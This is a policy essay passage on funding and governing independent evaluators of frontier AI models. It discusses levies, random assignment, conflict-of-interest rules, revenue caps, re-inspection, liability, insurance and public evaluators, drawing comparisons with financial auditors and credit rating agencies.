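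If a developer pays a higher levy for each major new model, it has a reason to call that model a minor update. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, would instead charge each company 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that each leading company would pay between $10 million and $50 million. Five such companies would together pay between $50 million and $250 million, and none would save money by avoiding an evaluation. A company that spent heavily on data centres but trained few dangerous models would pay too much, although even $50 million is small compared with capital spending of $100 billion.

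Koivula and Tlaie's fund would be voluntary, and its first money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, the association of frontier developers. Garcia and Siegel Singh, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, also propose an opt-in fee. Their federal clearinghouse would accredit AI auditors, assign them to audits and help finance new ones. Voluntary membership might lead developers to join sooner and make the plan easier for Congress to pass. But developers could stay out if they expected a bad result, or leave after receiving one.

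Meta's Oversight Board hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta voluntarily put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the board's first six years, so it could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

A developer could also keep paying an AI fund but stop giving evaluators access to its models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* therefore recommends agreements that tie several years of funding to access, including to models the developer uses only internally.

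Compulsory fees have a longer record. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews of their products. Public companies and brokers fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 to oversee financial auditors, and they face legal action if they refuse to pay. Neither is an exact precedent, because the FDA does its own reviews and public companies still choose their own auditors. The Gujarat experiment, which combined central payment with random assignment, is closer to what Kalkar and colleagues propose.

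Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which recommended pooled funding, also called for safeguards against developers shopping for evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

### Matching evaluators to models

Random assignment prevents developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, but it may select one without the necessary expertise. If only one of four evaluators understands biological risks, a simple lottery would assign an unqualified one to that work three times out of four. The administrator can avoid this by using the skill list from the earlier example to draw only from evaluators approved for that kind of work.

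If only one evaluator qualifies, evaluators can't be chosen at random. The developer and the evaluator then know they will work together every year, and the evaluator may grow friendly with the developer or start to rely on the work. Koivula and Tlaie would make evaluators rotate after a set period, as Britain requires of listed companies' auditors. But if no one else can do the job, rotation would bring in an incompetent evaluator. An administrator could instead pay a second team to repeat part of the work, and use grants to train a competitor.

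Developers need some right to object to an assignment, since the administrator may overlook a conflict of interest or a gap in an evaluator's skills. But a developer could abuse that right to choose its own evaluator, for example by getting two of three qualified evaluators removed. Kalkar and colleagues would accept objections only if the developer documents the conflict or gap. The administrator could also publish how often each developer objects and to which evaluators.

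Another drawback of a lottery is that careful evaluators get no more work than careless ones. Kalkar and colleagues would consider past quality reviews when assigning work, but also experience, which could favour incumbents. One solution would be to reserve some smaller evaluations for approved newcomers and count the results toward larger assignments.

### If someone captures the administrator

An evaluator that displeases the administrator of a compulsory fund may lose all its work, whereas one that loses a developer's business under the client-pays model can look for another client. With a fund, a developer could also focus on winning over one committee instead of a dozen evaluators. Ideological capture of the committee is possible too.

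Kalkar and colleagues propose fixed terms, published rules, an annual audit of the accounts and a public authority that approves the budget, much as the SEC does for the PCAOB. These measures would make it harder to secretly reward a friendly evaluator. They would do less to counter a shared belief, such as the belief that cyberattacks matter and harm to consumers does not.

The plan's main weakness is that it puts the administrator inside the body that decides which evaluators qualify. The administrator would have its own governors, but a minister who controlled the parent body's budget or appointments might still influence both. Two separate institutions would cost more and might disagree about an evaluator's abilities. The extra cost seems worthwhile for a compulsory system, because an evaluator treated unfairly by one institution would have a better chance of proving it to the other.

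### The rating board that the SEC never set up

Congress considered assigning credit rating agencies in a similar way. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a government body choose which agency would give each new structured product its first rating, which would have stopped banks and other arrangers from shopping for a generous rating.

The Senate backed the assignment system, but the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, required the SEC to study it first. According to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman, the SEC then had to introduce the system unless it decided that an alternative would better serve investors and the public.

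The SEC sent its study to Congress on 18 December 2012. The law firm Orrick reports that the study considered having the SEC assign agencies, finding other ways to pay them, and expanding an existing programme that gives product information to agencies the arranger did not hire, so that they can publish their own ratings. The study recommended a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss all three options. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) said SEC staff wanted more research before deciding how to proceed.

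The SEC never created the assignment system, but Congress didn't repeal the provision, which still appears in the U.S. Code's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings* (2018). The delay suited the agencies that arrangers already preferred, but that alone doesn't show that those agencies caused it. SEC staff also had real questions to answer, such as how an official would judge which agency could best rate a complicated product.

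The default failed because the law gave the SEC no deadline for choosing. An AI law could avoid this by naming the administrator and setting a date on which assignment begins automatically, even if the agency is still studying alternatives. The system might be clumsy at first, but the legislature could limit that risk by starting with one kind of evaluation.

### Rules for evaluators that developers still pay

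Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 toward alternatives to evaluators being paid by the companies they assess. They listed insurers, regulators, business customers and industry levies as possible funders, but found too little evidence to recommend one. In August 2026 California's legislators chose to let evaluators take market-rate fees from the companies they assess. Much of evaluators' independence will therefore have to come from conflict-of-interest rules for now.

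The best-known set of independence rules for AI evaluators is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. It prohibits payment that depends on the result, lets evaluators decide their own methods, and requires them to disclose possible conflicts, including financial dependence on a client. People who directly own shares in the company being evaluated, or whose immediate family does, may not work on the evaluation.

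Brundage and colleagues are less strict about shares. They would bar the lead auditor from owning any directly, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. Many experts on frontier models used to work for developers and hold private-company shares that they cannot easily sell. Excluding all of them could leave too few people to do the work. The compromise is riskiest when the shareholder is the only team member who understands a test, because the lead auditor then has to trust that person's judgement.

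A ban on all indirect ownership would be impractical, since anyone with a pension may own a little of several AI companies through an index fund. Such a small holding gives an evaluator hardly any reason to protect one developer, but a large stake in a company that owns much of the developer gives it more reason. Brundage and colleagues say the field still needs detailed rules for cases like the latter.

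They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Someone who has just left a developer may be reluctant to criticise former colleagues, and someone who hopes to join one may be reluctant to offend a future employer. Bak-Coleman found that AEF-1's employment check misses both cases. But a long ban would exclude many of the people who know the systems best, and might discourage others from working for an evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors, under a lead auditor with no such ties. They suggest that the lead auditor sign the findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing and would make it harder for the lead auditor to act as a front for the subcontractor.

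Selling advice creates a different conflict. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. An AI evaluator that also sold repairs could find faults, be paid to fix them, and then approve its own repairs the following year. Kalkar and colleagues propose a ban on selling advice that would also cover repairs. A developer would lose some convenience, but the evaluator could still explain each fault in its report, and another firm could help fix it.

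### A revenue cap that favours large firms

Regulators often limit how much of an auditor's income may come from a single client. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual benchmark in other fields is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Such a limit would be harder to meet in frontier AI, which has few large buyers. An evaluator with five equal clients gets 20 per cent of its income from each, so it would break either limit. It would need at least seven equal clients to meet the 15 per cent limit and ten to meet the 10 per cent one.

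In a hypothetical example, a specialist laboratory earns $6 million a year, including $1.5 million (25 per cent) from one developer. A professional services firm earns $50 billion, including $100 million (0.2 per cent) from the same developer. If evaluators could get no more than 15 per cent of their income from one developer, the laboratory would have to find enough other clients to raise its total income to $10 million, or give up about $706,000 of the developer's business. The second figure allows for the resulting drop in its total income. The large firm could get up to $7.5 billion of its $50 billion from the developer.

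The cap is justified for the specialist, which might have to dismiss a quarter of its staff if it lost the client, but it wrongly treats the large firm as safe. Suppose that only $2 million of the $100 million is for evaluation, the other $98 million is for consulting, and the unit that does both has a total income of $250 million. Losing the developer would barely affect the firm as a whole, but the unit would lose 40 per cent of its income, and its managers might lose their bonuses or their jobs.

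| Test, with invented limits | Specialist | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Client supplies no more than 15 per cent of the firm's income | Fails, at 25 per cent | Passes, at 0.2 per cent |
| Client supplies no more than 15 per cent of the unit's income | Fails, at 25 per cent | Fails, at 40 per cent |
| Client buys nothing but evaluation | Passes | Fails, because of the $98 million in consulting |
| 30 per cent limit for a firm's first three years, then 15 per cent | Passes if new | Passes |

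Measuring income by unit treats the firms more evenly, but it would exclude both, and the large firm could merge units to lower the percentage. The ban on other business is easier to check and addresses the large firm's main conflict of interest. A temporary 30 per cent limit gives the specialist time to find more clients, as the SEC's exemptions did for small rating agencies. A sensible rule would combine the ban with the temporary limit, so that the specialist could continue for now and the large firm could qualify by giving up its consulting for the developer.

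Brundage and colleagues also suspect that frontier AI may need a higher cap than 10 or 15 per cent. Several of them work for evaluators that a low cap might exclude, but the arithmetic supports their view. They add that evaluators could stay under a cap by also working for companies outside frontier AI. In the example, an evaluator with five developers paying $1.5 million each would need another $2.5 million from elsewhere to reduce each developer's share of its revenue to 15 per cent.

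A cap on income does not cover what a developer gives for free. METR would pass every test in the table, even though it depends on developers for access to models. Regulators should ask evaluators to report free access and computing credits alongside their fees, and should stop developers from withdrawing that access after a critical report.

### Publication and re-inspection

An independent finding does little good if the developer can hide it. METR's dispute with Anthropic over redactions shows that even a well-known evaluator may have to publish its conclusions without the evidence. SecureBio, which follows AEF-1, has a stricter policy. It withholds dangerous information and protected intellectual property, but does not let developers redact its results to hide poor performance. When it redacts something, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

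A new evaluator might not be able to negotiate such terms. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend standard contracts. A developer that offers every evaluator the same terms cannot look for one willing to accept worse terms. A state could go further and make publication rights a condition of designation. Some other body would still have to settle disputes over whether a passage contains a trade secret.

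Readers also need someone to check the evaluator's work. The PCAOB does this for financial audits by inspecting parts of them, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit for AI. It would write standards subject to government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, an evaluator that could not support its conclusions would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious failures would stop it from getting new assignments.

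The size of the penalty matters as much as the inspections. Suppose an overseer re-checks one in five evaluations and recognises leniency half the time, so a lenient evaluator has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. If leniency keeps a client that brings the specialist $500,000 a year in profit, a fine would have to exceed $5 million, almost the specialist's entire annual income, to outweigh one year's gain. If the same client brings the large firm $20 million in profit, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. A standard fine of $1 million would deter neither, and would hurt the specialist far more.

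Suspension from future work is a better penalty because firms with more business lose more from it. It may be hard to use against a firm that does half the country's evaluations, since developers would have trouble finding a replacement. An agency that keeps the market open to new evaluators makes its threat of suspension more credible.

### Liability and insurance

A legislature could instead let people sue an evaluator that approves a dangerous model. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) compares AI evaluators to financial gatekeepers, such as auditors, who can prevent misconduct by refusing to approve a client's accounts. In theory, a gatekeeper with many clients will not risk its reputation for one of them. The theory fails if outsiders cannot tell when the gatekeeper has made a mistake, or if one client's fees are worth more to it than its reputation, and both conditions are likely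 in AI evaluation.

After rating agencies failed in the 2008 financial crisis, some scholars saw a case for strict liability, under which a gatekeeper pays for harm even if it was careful. Langenbucher argues that strict liability would not suit AI. Financial auditors work with settled rules, but the law and standards for AI are still changing, so even a careful evaluator may not know what a court will later expect.

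Strict liability could also drive evaluators out of the market. If a model had a 1 in 200 chance of causing $1 billion in harm despite a careful evaluation, the evaluator's expected liability would be $5 million, more than three times the specialist's $1.5 million fee. A large firm might take the work at a much higher price, but the specialist could not.

Some supporters of strict liability would cap the liability or link it to the client's fees. With a cap of ten times the fee, the specialist evaluator would owe at most $15 million, and its expected liability would fall to $75,000. It could add that to its price and buy insurance, if an insurer would sell it. The evaluator would pay only $15 million of the $1 billion owed to victims, so the developer would still have to be liable for the rest.

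Another option is to hold evaluators liable only for serious misconduct. The EU holds credit rating agencies liable for breaking the rules intentionally or through gross negligence, and requires issuers to rotate agencies in some cases. Brundage and colleagues would protect evaluators that act in good faith and follow established best practices. This would give newcomers a way to limit their risk, but whoever defines best practice would influence who gets sued as well as who qualifies.

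Langenbucher prefers to prevent failures through accreditation and independence rules like those for the EU's notified bodies. She would also have each client set up something like an audit committee, which in ordinary companies deals with the auditor on behalf of the board. For AI, the committee would need people who can translate between lawyers and engineers. The failures at PIP show that a certifier can meet such requirements and still do poor work, so re-inspection would also be necessary.

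AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to hire a strict evaluator. Brundage and colleagues also find this approach promising. But insurers compete for customers, and a developer could look for one that asked few questions. An insurer might also accept the risk of a disaster large enough to bankrupt it, because it can't lose more than it owns. Koivula and Tlaie warn that AI risks may be too global and interconnected for insurers to price the way they price car accidents. Insurance is therefore more promising for common, measurable harms than for catastrophes.

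### Public evaluators

A government evaluator does not depend on keeping clients, and a developer cannot replace it with a more lenient one. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, to see when governments do the auditing themselves. Public bodies were more involved when outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, checks were expensive and the information was sensitive.

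In aviation, public bodies help design the audit, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors. Stein and colleagues think advanced AI needs both approaches. They want public bodies to take part directly in safety tests that require access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, supervised by public bodies, could audit a company's management and security and test models through ordinary access.

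The study describes what governments do but does not measure whether public auditors find more faults. Governments may have taken over aviation safety because it was politically important, or because private inspectors had failed. Still, the division of labour makes sense for AI, because developers have the most power over private evaluators in the tests that need the most secret information.

A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff for this work. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart had far less. Stein and colleagues propose paying for more staff with both public money and industry fees. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has long taken money from both the US government and vehicle makers, but keeps its scientific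 reviewers separate from its sponsors.

Public testers could also make eligibility criteria harder to capture. An agency whose own staff had tested frontier models would depend less on developers and established evaluators to explain what competence means. Kalkar and colleagues do not want the body that approves evaluators to also perform evaluations, because it could favour its own methods or protect its share of the work. A separate public laboratory could avoid this conflict by advising on the criteria without deciding who meets them.

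Politicians can still threaten a public evaluator's independence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the US Commerce Department, now report informally to a White House office. A president might want a favourable evaluation of a company that supports the administration, or an unfavourable one of a critic. Garcia and Siegel Singh think recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for any federal agency to stay independent, which is one reason they want private auditors to do the testing.

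Their own clearinghouse would face the same pressure, because the federal government would oversee it. A law could require the public evaluator to publish any instructions it receives from politicians and, if the courts allow it, protect its director from dismissal without good cause. The law could also give at least one private evaluator equal access to each model and the right to publish, so that the White House could not suppress a finding by controlling a single office.
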